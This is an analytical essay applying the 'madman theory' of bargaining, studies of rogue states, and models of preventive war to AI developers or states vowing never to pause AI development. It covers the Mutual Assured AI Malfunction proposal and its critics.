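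Sanctions test whether leaders thought to be mad can withstand outside pressure. In *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions*, Meilin Li (2025) examined every case of sanctions by the United States, the United Nations or the European Union from 1989 to 2012. She matched leaders who had a reputation for madness with otherwise similar leaders who did not, and found that those with the reputation were less likely to back down. She argues that they want to protect their reputation, much as Kreps and Wilson's incumbent fights one challenger to deter the next.

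This is the most encouraging result for an actor that wants to look unstoppable, since rivals who expect sanctions to fail may not impose them. However, every leader in the sample was already under sanctions, so the reputation had not prevented sanctions in these cases. Holding out may also have hurt these leaders more than giving way would have. If a government cut off chip supplies to a company that had vowed never to pause, the company might refuse to yield and still fall behind without them.

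### The price at home

Survey experiments avoid one weakness of the historical data, in which a leader's reputation for madness is hard to separate from past invasions. A researcher can describe the same dispute to everyone and vary only how mad the leader seems. In five such experiments, reported in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Joshua Schwartz (2023) found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, which is clearer support for the strategy than most earlier research offered. But he also found significant disadvantages at home that could undermine those gains.

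The two results are connected. A threat is less frightening if the leader's own public may stop him from carrying it out, and foreign governments can see that opposition in opinion polls. Nixon worried about this when he cancelled his attack in 1969. Dictators have less to fear from public opinion, so the strategy may suit them better, although McManus's data suggest that it hasn't worked well for them overall.

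Schwartz's survey respondents were reacting to an imaginary crisis. They had no intelligence services to consult and their cities were not at risk, so the results are better evidence about first reactions than about what governments decide. The survey also covered only one confrontation, and the fear that a leader will make further demands may take longer to develop than a survey allows.

For an AI company, the home audience would include staff and customers as well as voters. A chief executive who seemed indifferent to danger might impress a competitor but lose the safety researchers needed to build the next model. Voters alarmed by the same performance could press their government to regulate, which would make a pause more likely.

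### Trump as a test case

Donald Trump has claimed the advantage of seeming mad more openly than Nixon did. During the 2024 campaign he said that China's president, Xi Jinping, would not blockade Taiwan because Xi "knows I'm fucking crazy". McManus (2025), in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, collects claims by Trump's defenders. A think tank allied with Trump credited his unpredictability with keeping Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine in his first term, and a newspaper columnist argued that it had pushed Israel into a ceasefire in Gaza. Such claims are hard to check because nobody knows what would have happened under a calmer president.

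Just after Trump returned to office in January 2025, McManus wrote that his reputation for madness might deter China and Russia from attacking their neighbours. She also warned that China would be more likely to challenge the United States if it expected punishment whatever it did, and that Iran and North Korea would be less willing to give up their nuclear programmes if they thought he might overthrow their governments. She thought he would need to show that his madness had limits.

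The clearest early test was over trade. In April 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the approach "strategic uncertainty", a term he attributed to game theory. Trump then suspended many of the tariffs within days as markets fell. China matched his increases instead of giving way, until American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. In May both governments agreed to cut these tariffs sharply.

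Seitz and Talmadge argued in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020) that madman behaviour doesn't work. In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (November 2025), they applied three of their objections to Trump's trade policy: leaders find it hard to convince others that they are mad, erratic behaviour obscures what they want, and nobody can rely on their promises. On the first point, Seitz and Talmadge think Trump's retreats gave him a reputation as a reckless president who still cares about costs. Some on Wall Street reportedly called this pattern of retreat TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

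Trump's dealings with Canada show the other two problems. He justified his tariffs at various times by citing drug smuggling, low defence spending and unfair trade, so Canadian officials couldn't easily tell which concession would satisfy him. He had negotiated the existing trade agreement in his first term and then reopened the dispute. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services that Trump had objected to, and about a month later he raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent.

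Defenders of the madman theory can answer that other countries did give way. Britain made concessions, and in July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. Seitz and Talmadge attribute Britain's concessions to the size of the American economy, which would give any president leverage. That is plausible, but economic strength can't fully explain which countries gave way, because Canada depends on the American market far more than Britain does and still had no settlement in November 2025. Canada's experience fits the argument about assurance better than it fits the madman theory or an explanation based on economic power alone.

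Later assessments also disagree. An article in Asia Times argues that threats over Greenland strained NATO without producing compliance, and that military strikes on Iran left the limits of escalation unclear. James Boys, a researcher at University College London, argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, though at enormous risk, according to the Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), which introduces his book on Nixon and Trump. Most of this writing is commentary on a presidency still under way, and many of the critics were sceptical before it began.

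If Trump vowed that America would never pause AI, Beijing could judge the vow against this record. He backed away from tariffs when markets fell, so Beijing might conclude that a crash in AI shares would make him back down too. But conceding did not protect Canada, which gives Beijing a reason to keep racing whether or not the vow was sincere.

### Announcing the act

A leader who says he is only acting mad reveals that he is calculating. Nixon at least kept his plan secret. According to a report that McManus cites, Trump told his negotiators during his first term to warn South Korea that "This guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute", and the story soon became public. Foreign Policy's *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* (2025) notes that Trump had been advertising his willingness to be a little crazy since his first campaign.

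Openness may do less damage than it seems to. In Kreps and Wilson's model, challengers stay out even when they suspect a bluff, and giving way in public ruins the incumbent. On this view, Trump's retreats over tariffs hurt his reputation more than his boasts did. Familiarity may also have hurt it. Drezner (2025), in *The Madman Theory Plays Itself Out*, called Trump a "known commodity" just after the 2024 election and quoted another political scientist's view that Trump's actions had become far easier to predict.

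An AI developer has less to hide, because it can say openly that it wants to win almost no matter what it takes. It would weaken that vow only by explaining that it made the vow to get competitors to give up. Competitors would then know that the developer expected to gain from being believed, and could reasonably wait to see what it did when it became frightened of one of its own models.

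## How states treat rivals they consider irrational

Since the 1990s, American governments have called several hostile countries rogue states, a contested label for states that supposedly ignore international rules and are hard to deter. American leaders have also described some of these countries' rulers as madmen. The United States has attacked three of the four best-known rogue states, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and has held back only from North Korea. This record weakens the case for an AI developer trying to protect itself by seeming impossible to reason with.

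### A label for enemies

In July 1985, President Ronald Reagan blamed attacks on "outlaw states" and the "misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals" behind them, as American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy* recounts. In 1994, Anthony Lake, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, put Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in this category and recommended isolating them. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush announced that America might use force to stop such states from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, this doctrine reflected the belief that rogue states were irrational and might attack the United States or give weapons to terrorists.

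The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil* argues that labels such as "rogue" can rally the public in democracies against states that seek weapons of mass destruction and sponsor terrorism.

Robert Litwak, a former official at the National Security Council, objected that politics also decided which countries received the "rogue state" label. He pointed out that Cuba was on the list although it was neither developing such weapons nor supporting terrorism, according to the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive*. He attributed its inclusion to the influence of Cuban-Americans opposed to Fidel Castro. Syria and Pakistan had links to terrorism but escaped the label because Washington needed their help. Litwak added that once a country was on the list, American leaders found it politically difficult to do anything but isolate it, which hampered their attempts to deal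 with North Korea and Iran.

If Litwak is right, the label mostly shows which countries Washington regards as enemies and reveals little about how their governments make decisions. In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato criticise those who mistake hostility for irrationality. According to *Evil?*, a review in The Misesian, they warn that this mistake leads to war, because overwhelming force seems the only way to deal with a dictator who doesn't respond to incentives.

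### The dispute over deterrence

Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued in the 1990s that people had learned less about deterrence from the Cold War than they thought. American policy towards the Soviet Union had not failed, but this didn't prove the same policy would work on other opponents. He expected it to fail against regional powers with weapons of mass destruction, because deterrence theory assumes a rational and therefore predictable opponent.

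The Strategic Advisory Group, a panel advising the command responsible for America's nuclear forces (US Strategic Command), had already rejected this kind of argument in *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995). The panel said that deterrence had never required rational opponents. Stalin was in charge when the Soviet nuclear build-up began, and the panel considered him hardly more rational than the new regional leaders.

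The panel's most relevant example was the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush warned the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, in a letter that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq did not use them. UN inspectors later found copies of the letter wherever they went in Iraq. However, the letter also warned against destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells, so the threat worked at best in part.

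Derek Smith's book *Deterring America* (2006) takes a more cautious view than the panel's. Smith accepts that an opponent may misread a threat, care more about the outcome than the state making the threat does, or be unable to back down without losing face. But Jeffrey Record, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found little evidence so far that rogue states could not be deterred. Smith also warns that attacking states merely for having weapons of mass destruction would encourage others to acquire them. Powell (2003) concluded in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* that the theory remained useful as nuclear weapons spread, but that its implications varied with the conditions.

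A rational government can also be impossible to deter. The American Interest's *With Nothing to Lose* (2013) argued that Iranian leaders about to lose power, and possibly their lives, might launch a nuclear weapon as a parting shot. Retaliation would hardly frighten them by then. Muammar Gaddafi did not use the several tonnes of mustard gas he still had when he was losing Libya's civil war in 2011, but one case proves little. On this argument, a state's rivals have a reason not to push it to collapse, whether or not they think its leaders are sane.

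### Whether rogue states start more conflicts

Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, tested the assumption that rogue states are unusually aggressive. They studied the states that American policymakers had consistently called rogues since 1980, along with others that met the supposed criteria. Their data covered 1980 to 2001 (Trumbore 2008, *Current Projects*). As a group, these states were no more likely than others to get into militarised disputes, initiate military action or use force first.

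A group average can hide individual aggressors such as Iraq, which invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. The test also covered few rogue states, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and American forces stationed nearby may have restrained some of them. Even so, the result counts against a policy that treated every country on the list as an aggressor. It doesn't conflict with McManus's evidence that leaders thought to be mad face more challenges, because that evidence concerns how other states treat those leaders.

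Mitchell and Trumbore, in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, defined rogue states by how badly they violated human rights, and got a different result. Under this definition, rogue status raised the chance that a state would claim another's territory by as much as 500 per cent. Claiming land is much less serious than invading it, but human rights abuse seems to have been a better warning sign than a place on Washington's list.

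### Leaving rivals unsure about weapons

A weak state can try to frighten rivals by seeming either irrational or well armed. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power that must decide whether to attack a small power. The small power may have secretly built advanced weapons, and it can admit or refuse inspectors.

State A may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that attacks whether or not state B is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if B seems weak enough. B doesn't know which type A is, and A doesn't know whether B is normal or "crazy", meaning it might do something especially dangerous with its weapons, such as sharing them with terrorists. A crazy B still reasons sensibly, but its aims differ from those of a normal B.

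If inspectors reveal whether B is armed, both hawks and opportunists will attack an unarmed B, so B has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, an opportunist can't tell whether B is armed, and some opportunists hold back. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It protects an unarmed B and reduces its incentive to pay for weapons. But B can't give up weapons completely, because A would then know it was unarmed. A normal B therefore tries to arm some of the time.

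If state B succeeds in arming, it may also prefer to hide its weapons, because if it displays them unexpectedly, state A may conclude that B is crazy and attack. A crazy B gains more than a normal one from keeping its weapons in peace, so it has more reason to risk revealing them.

For example, suppose A's payoff from attacking an unarmed B is anywhere from −10 to 10, with all values equally likely. If B is armed, A's payoff from attacking is 10 lower. Leaving an armed B alone lowers A's payoff by 1 if B is normal and by 11 if B is crazy, and A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance B is crazy. An attack lowers B's payoff by 10 if B is unarmed and by 2 if B is armed. A weapons programme lowers B's payoff by 1.6 and succeeds half the time. If inspections cost almost nothing, the model gives these results.

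| | Inspectors reveal everything | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 28% |
| Chance of attack if B is armed | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if B is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 30% | 40% |
| Payoff that a normal B expects | −4.2 | −4.0 |

B gains slightly from ambiguity, mainly because it spends less on weapons. Doves and hawks on A's side also gain, because B is less likely to be armed. But some opportunists now attack an armed B that they would have left alone had they known about its weapons. Ambiguity therefore suits a state without weapons much better than one with them.

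In this example, a reputation for madness makes state B's weapons less effective at deterring an attack by state A. This works against the madman strategy, which tries to combine weapons with apparent madness. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is crazy, B's visible weapons reduce the chance of attack from 50 to 10 per cent. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, the weapons reduce the chance of attack only to 30 per cent. At 90 per cent, they don't reduce it at all, because A is as afraid of leaving the weapons in B's hands as it is of fighting.

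A's message can also affect whether B arms. In another equilibrium of the model, opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks send a conciliatory message. If A demands inspections, B always tries to arm so that it will have something to show the inspectors. After a conciliatory message, B arms less often. But if hawks are too common, B will suspect that the conciliatory message comes from a hawk, and this equilibrium no longer holds.

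### Iraq and Libya

Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime's inner workings which found that Saddam told his closest colleagues the weapons were gone. However, he refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States. His bluff therefore reached two rivals at once, a complication that Baliga and Sjöström left to later work. Iran did not attack, though it might not have attacked even without the bluff. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

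Saddam's reputation for madness probably contributed, but few intelligence analysts thought he was irrational. McManus quotes a British psychological assessment from November 2002 that called him "by no means irrational" but described him as a risk-taker who wanted ever more power. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, wrote of Saddam's "megalomaniacal passions". Officials who saw him this way doubted that any concession would satisfy him, so his decision to readmit inspectors in late 2002 did not reassure them.

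The Clinton administration had also faced Saddam Hussein and, from 1998, a lack of inspections. It bombed Iraq briefly that year but otherwise contained him, believing that he cared most about staying in power. Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons does not fully explain the invasion. The attacks of September 2001 and the Bush administration's greater willingness to intervene also mattered.

Iraq was also weak, and McManus accepts that the United States might have been more cautious with a stronger opponent. American leaders wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons frightening enough to justify a war. This belief did not deter them from attacking, because they thought they could defeat Iraq even if it had chemical weapons.

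Gaddafi had a worse reputation for irrationality. Reagan called him the "mad dog of the Middle East", and American officials repeated rumours that disease or drugs had affected his mind. In April 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, the United States bombed Libya, including the barracks where Gaddafi lived. McManus concludes that Reagan's officials probably hoped to kill him because they did not think they could influence him. They also wanted to protect America's reputation for responding to attacks, so they might have bombed Libya even if Gaddafi had seemed sane.

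Reagan's officials had thought Gaddafi could not be influenced, but in December 2003 he made a deal to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and relations with the West improved. When Libyans rebelled in 2011 and Gaddafi threatened to crush them, NATO aircraft attacked his forces. Rebels captured and killed him that October.

Disarmament may have made it easier for NATO to intervene, but Libya's nuclear programme had been years away from producing a bomb. The rebellion and the danger of a massacre are enough to explain why the intervention began. McManus suggests that a lingering belief that Gaddafi could not be reasoned with may explain why the Obama administration hardly tried to negotiate, although little evidence of its private discussions is available. In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament the result of an invasion tactic. A promise not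 to attack is harder to believe after a government that gave up its weapons has fallen to a foreign-backed rebellion.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's enemies have often called its leaders mad, but its main protection in the early crises was its location. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Smith found that the United States rejected war in 1993–94 and 2003–06 mostly for reasons unrelated to North Korea's weapons of mass destruction. These included the damage North Korea's conventional forces could do to South Korea, uncertainty about the North's nuclear intentions and, in the second crisis, the war in Iraq.

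At first North Korea was vague about its nuclear programme. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that if they reported that the country had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could reach the American mainland, which made an attack even more dangerous for the United States. The programme has brought severe UN sanctions and isolation, and the country remains one of the poorest in Asia.

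There is little sign that seeming mad added much to North Korea's protection from attack. According to research that McManus cites, its leaders, like Nixon and Khrushchev, failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. North Korea's opponents held back because they expected it to fight back if attacked, as any government would.

Iran stopped short of building a nuclear bomb, but by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level power stations need and not far below the level normally used in weapons. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military commanders on 13 June, and American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger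 war, and strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to JURIST's *US-Iran War* (2026), keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons was still one of their main aims, although the commentary found no plausible sign of a short-term nuclear threat from Tehran.

Iran's enemies had disagreed for years about whether its leaders were rational. In 2009 Benjamin Netanyahu, soon to be Israel's prime minister, called them a "messianic apocalyptic cult". In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, the highest-ranking American officer, called Iran a rational actor. By the time Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, Iran had much more enriched uranium, and Israel had severely weakened both Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, whose rockets had made an attack on Iran more dangerous. These changes explain the timing better than Netanyahu's opinion, which he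 had already expressed in 2009.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a state may be most exposed when it has completed some but not all of the steps towards a powerful weapon. Iran was in that position in 2025. North Korea had passed through the same stage, but the threat of its artillery deterred an attack.

| State | How its enemies saw its leaders | What it could threaten | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
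| Iraq in 2003 | Calculating but never satisfied | A weak army and weapons it no longer had | Invasion |
| Libya in 2011 | Unpredictable, despite better relations | Very little, after ending its nuclear programme | NATO bombing and overthrow |
| North Korea | Often called mad | Seoul, and later American cities | No attack, but sanctions and isolation |
| Iran in 2025–26 | Fanatical to some, rational to others | Missiles and weakened allies, but no bomb | Bombing, then war |

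Of the four states, only North Korea escaped attack. Its ability to do serious and immediate harm to an attacker explains this better than a reputation for madness, since enemies of all four states called their leaders mad at some point. Four cases cannot prove this, especially since North Korea also borders China, which fought for it in the 1950s. But North Korea avoided attack in 1994, before it had a usable nuclear weapon, which suggests that the ability to retaliate mattered more than the type of weapon.

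### When a superpower tries to seem irrational

While American leaders were warning about irrational enemies, the Strategic Command's advisers recommended that America seem somewhat irrational itself. In *SAG Study*, Kristensen (2005) traces their work to 1993, when the head of the command asked what would make a nuclear threat credible to a regional power. Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, led the work and presented the results in April 1995.

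The Strategic Advisory Group advised that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". It thought enemies would be more afraid if some parts of the American government or military appeared potentially "out of control". It said America's "national persona" should include the possibility of becoming "irrational and vindictive" if someone attacked its vital interests. Government Executive (1998) reported that the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, had obtained sections of the group's paper under the Freedom of Information Act.

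The rest of the advice was more careful. The panel wanted America to state clearly what it would not tolerate and to be vague only about how it would respond. It also recognised the need for assurance, insisting that an enemy must always see a "door to salvation" if it changed course.

The panel also gave a reason to doubt that the United States could convincingly appear irrational. It repeated a gruesome, unconfirmed story that Soviet agents in Lebanon had stopped attacks on their citizens by mutilating a militant leader's son, but admitted that American society would never condone such an act. Enemies could see that too. The month Robinson presented the work, the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The panel thought such pledges were a mistake, but they helped persuade other countries to sign the treaty.

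It is unclear whether the advice about irrationality changed American policy. Kristensen's list of five key findings from the paper does not include seeming irrational. The panel's examples also do not show that apparent madness worked. Bush's warning to Saddam was a calm threat backed by overwhelming force, and Saddam had good reason to believe it without doubting Bush's sanity.

### Whether a leading AI power resembles a weak state

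The United States, whose vow never to pause AI development would matter most, has little in common with Iraq or Libya. Its nuclear weapons would deter an invasion even if its president seemed rational, so it doesn't need to look irrational to survive.

An AI power that wants to push its rivals out of the race would also be asking for more than states like North Korea did. North Korea's leaders mainly wanted to be left in power, which the United States could tolerate. Those rivals may come to think their own survival is at stake, which would put them, rather than the AI power, closer to North Korea's position.

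In Baliga and Sjöström's model, China could be the small power and frontier AI the weapon it might build. The comparison is rough, since China already has nuclear weapons and AI has many peaceful uses, but the model suggests how a vow never to pause could make a later offer of restraint less believable. In the numerical example, the small power trusts a conciliatory message only if hawks make up less than 40 per cent of the doves and hawks who might send it. If Washington had promised dominance and refused to slow for years, Beijing would have reason to estimate a much higher share. It might then keep building even if a later American government sincerely wanted both sides to stop.

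A company is more like a weak state than a strong one. It has no army, and its government can cut off its chips or order it to stop. If the government fears that the company is reckless and has built something dangerous, the company is in a position like Saddam's, with a frightening reputation and little ability to retaliate. The company may have more protection if the economy or the armed forces depend on its models, because shutting it down would also hurt the government. But a reputation for recklessness would give officials a reason to end that dependence by finding another supplier.

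## Preventive attack and sabotage against an AI project that will not stop

The United States attacked Iraq and Iran partly because it feared weapons they might have later. A preventive attack uses force now to stop another country from becoming stronger later. Such an attack can make sense even when both governments are rational and well informed. A believable vow never to pause AI development raises the risk of one, because it makes a rival more certain that power will shift away from it.

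### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys things that two states could have shared, so there should be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states can fail to reach such a bargain even when they know each other's strength and aims, because a state that makes concessions today cannot bind itself to keep making them.

Suppose one state is growing stronger, and its rival could attack now, while the rival's chances are still good. The rival wants something in return for waiting. The rising state can offer everything there is to share today, plus promises about later years. But the rival knows that the rising state will want better terms once it is stronger. If the promises are worth too little, the rival attacks now.

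In Powell's model, the declining state attacks when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what war would destroy. One version of the model assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits and that both states are very patient. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the declining state does better by attacking when waiting would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of them, no shift is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

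The speed of the shift matters too. Powell describes an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that adds to military strength. They never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength. But if one concession makes strength jump, for example because it includes a mountain pass, war can follow. By analogy, an AI project that improved gradually might never give its rival a good moment to attack, while a sudden breakthrough might.

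Better information about a rival doesn't necessarily prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. An actor in a game of chicken gains when its rival fully believes it will not stop, but in Powell's model that belief can lead to war.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each round, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state can fight now and secure half of the stream, with a one-off loss of 2, which leaves it with 3. Or it can wait and take all of today's benefit. If the rival doesn't pause, the share the declining state could win by fighting in the next round drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

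In that case, fighting in the next round would bring only 3 − 2 = 1. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks. If the rival is certain to pause, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the declining state waits.

| Chance that the rival pauses | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now | Smallest loss of share that would make fighting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
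| 0 | 1.9 | 3 | 8 points |
| 25% | 2.35 | 3 | 10 points |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3 | 16 points |
| 75% | 3.25 | 3 | None |
| 100% | 3.7 | 3 | None |

If there is a 75 per cent chance of a pause, no loss of share is large enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile. After a very heavy loss, the declining state would accept getting nothing in later rounds rather than fight a war in which it would lose more than it could gain.

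More generally, let *p* be the share that fighting now secures, *c* its one-off cost, *D* the later loss of share, *d* the discount factor and *q* the chance that the rival pauses and the shift never comes. As long as fighting after the shift would still be worth its cost, meaning that (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) is at least *c*, the declining state fights now if

*p* + *d*(1 − *q*)*D*/(1 − *d*) > 1 + (1 − *d*)*c*.

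With the numbers above, the rival fights only if it puts the probability of a pause, *q*, below about 0.61. A reputation for never pausing sets *q* to zero. To be safe, the actor needs its rival to think a pause is fairly likely, but it doesn't have to promise one.

War between nuclear powers could cost far more than 2. If it cost more than 4 in this example, the declining state would do better to take today's benefit and accept whatever the rival left it afterwards, even nothing. Nuclear weapons may therefore rule out open war over AI, but a declining state might still be tempted to use less costly methods such as sabotage.

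Powell also describes a different reason to attack. Deterring a threat forever may cost more than removing it. At the same discount factor, a state that spends 0.3 per round on keeping up will spend the equivalent of 3 in total. A single attack that cost 2 and permanently ended the threat would be cheaper. A vow never to pause implies that this spending will never end.

In models like Powell's, a rising state gains by keeping the peace while it grows, as Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe. That is a reason for a leading AI developer to avoid frightening its rivals, and so to keep quiet about never stopping. (Monteiro and Debs criticise these models because some weak but rising states did go to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.)

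### How likely a preventive war is

Powell later admitted in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power. A country that sees a shift coming can also reduce it by moving money from civilian to military uses. In AI, that would mean racing harder instead of attacking. The strongest statistical evidence he found came from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power made their policies harder to reverse. Powell conceded that this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak, which includes relations between countries.

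Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and judged that the probability of war over AGI was low. They thought a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, a vow never to stop may be more dangerous for a laggard than for a leader, because a country that alone possessed AGI might attack a pursuer that had made the vow.

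American analysts are already discussing such an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges officials to rehearse when and how America might intervene to keep China from building AGI. This recommendation is not government policy. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. That war had other causes, but the strikes showed that data centres can become military targets.

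China might have little interest in attacking. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They would then want American laboratories to keep running so that they could spy on them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will attack AI projects appeared in March 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that a state should fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival controls the system, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company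 Scale AI.)

"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that states will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that expecting sabotage will discourage them from making such bids. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would act before its rival finished the project instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack.

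The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain this sequence in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited step for the start of a war.

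The main example of a project worth stopping in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. In Powell's model, this is the kind of large, fast shift in power that makes waiting dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy* contradicts the hope that rivals will give way to a leader who seems unstoppable. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence because such proposals assume that rivals will accept permanent inferiority or a risk of extinction. They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, since each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

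They would prefer a stalemate in which rival projects stay visible and vulnerable. That would mean allowing inspections, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The last idea resembles the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

### Objections to the theory

A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI progress comes in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could advance so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting superintelligence development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival waiting until research was fully automated would have very little time to respond.

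The state considering sabotage would also have trouble telling how far its rival had progressed. MIRI points out that developers can't reliably predict the capabilities of their own next models, and that a model may improve considerably after its initial training. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

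Sabotage may also achieve little, as MIRI expects it only to delay a project. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. These games are weak evidence that sabotage could become a normal part of the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

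Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the most advanced training depends on a few enormous sites. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Their case is strong, but it would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it. If sabotage works nine times in ten, a state that keeps racing still has a one-in-ten chance of success, which it would give up by halting. To make racing unattractive, the rival has to threaten more than the loss of the project, which brings the threat closer to one of war.

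Wildeford and Delaney worry most about war. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater danger than possible American domination. American leaders might count on that and continue their AI project.

### The reply, and a rival that races at all costs

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a threat can work without an exact red line. For example, no rival has knocked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks or, if talks failed, mild sabotage that showed they were serious.

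The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A country gains little by wrecking another's grid in peacetime, so even a vague threat may deter it. The gain from reaching superintelligence first could be enormous, so a state that wanted it would have more reason to test how far it could go before the threat was carried out.

On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most forecasts give rivals months or years to notice an intelligence recursion. They also argued that many of the dangers the critics described come from the race for superintelligence itself. The second point is fair, since governments could panic and attack without having heard of MAIM. But a government that has studied the theory and prepared for sabotage may be quicker to attempt it.

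Hendrycks and Khoja then considered a rival that pursues superintelligence "at all costs". Other states would step up their sabotage and aim it at the most dangerous methods, which might push the rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, everyone else would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would race at all costs if it foresaw this response.

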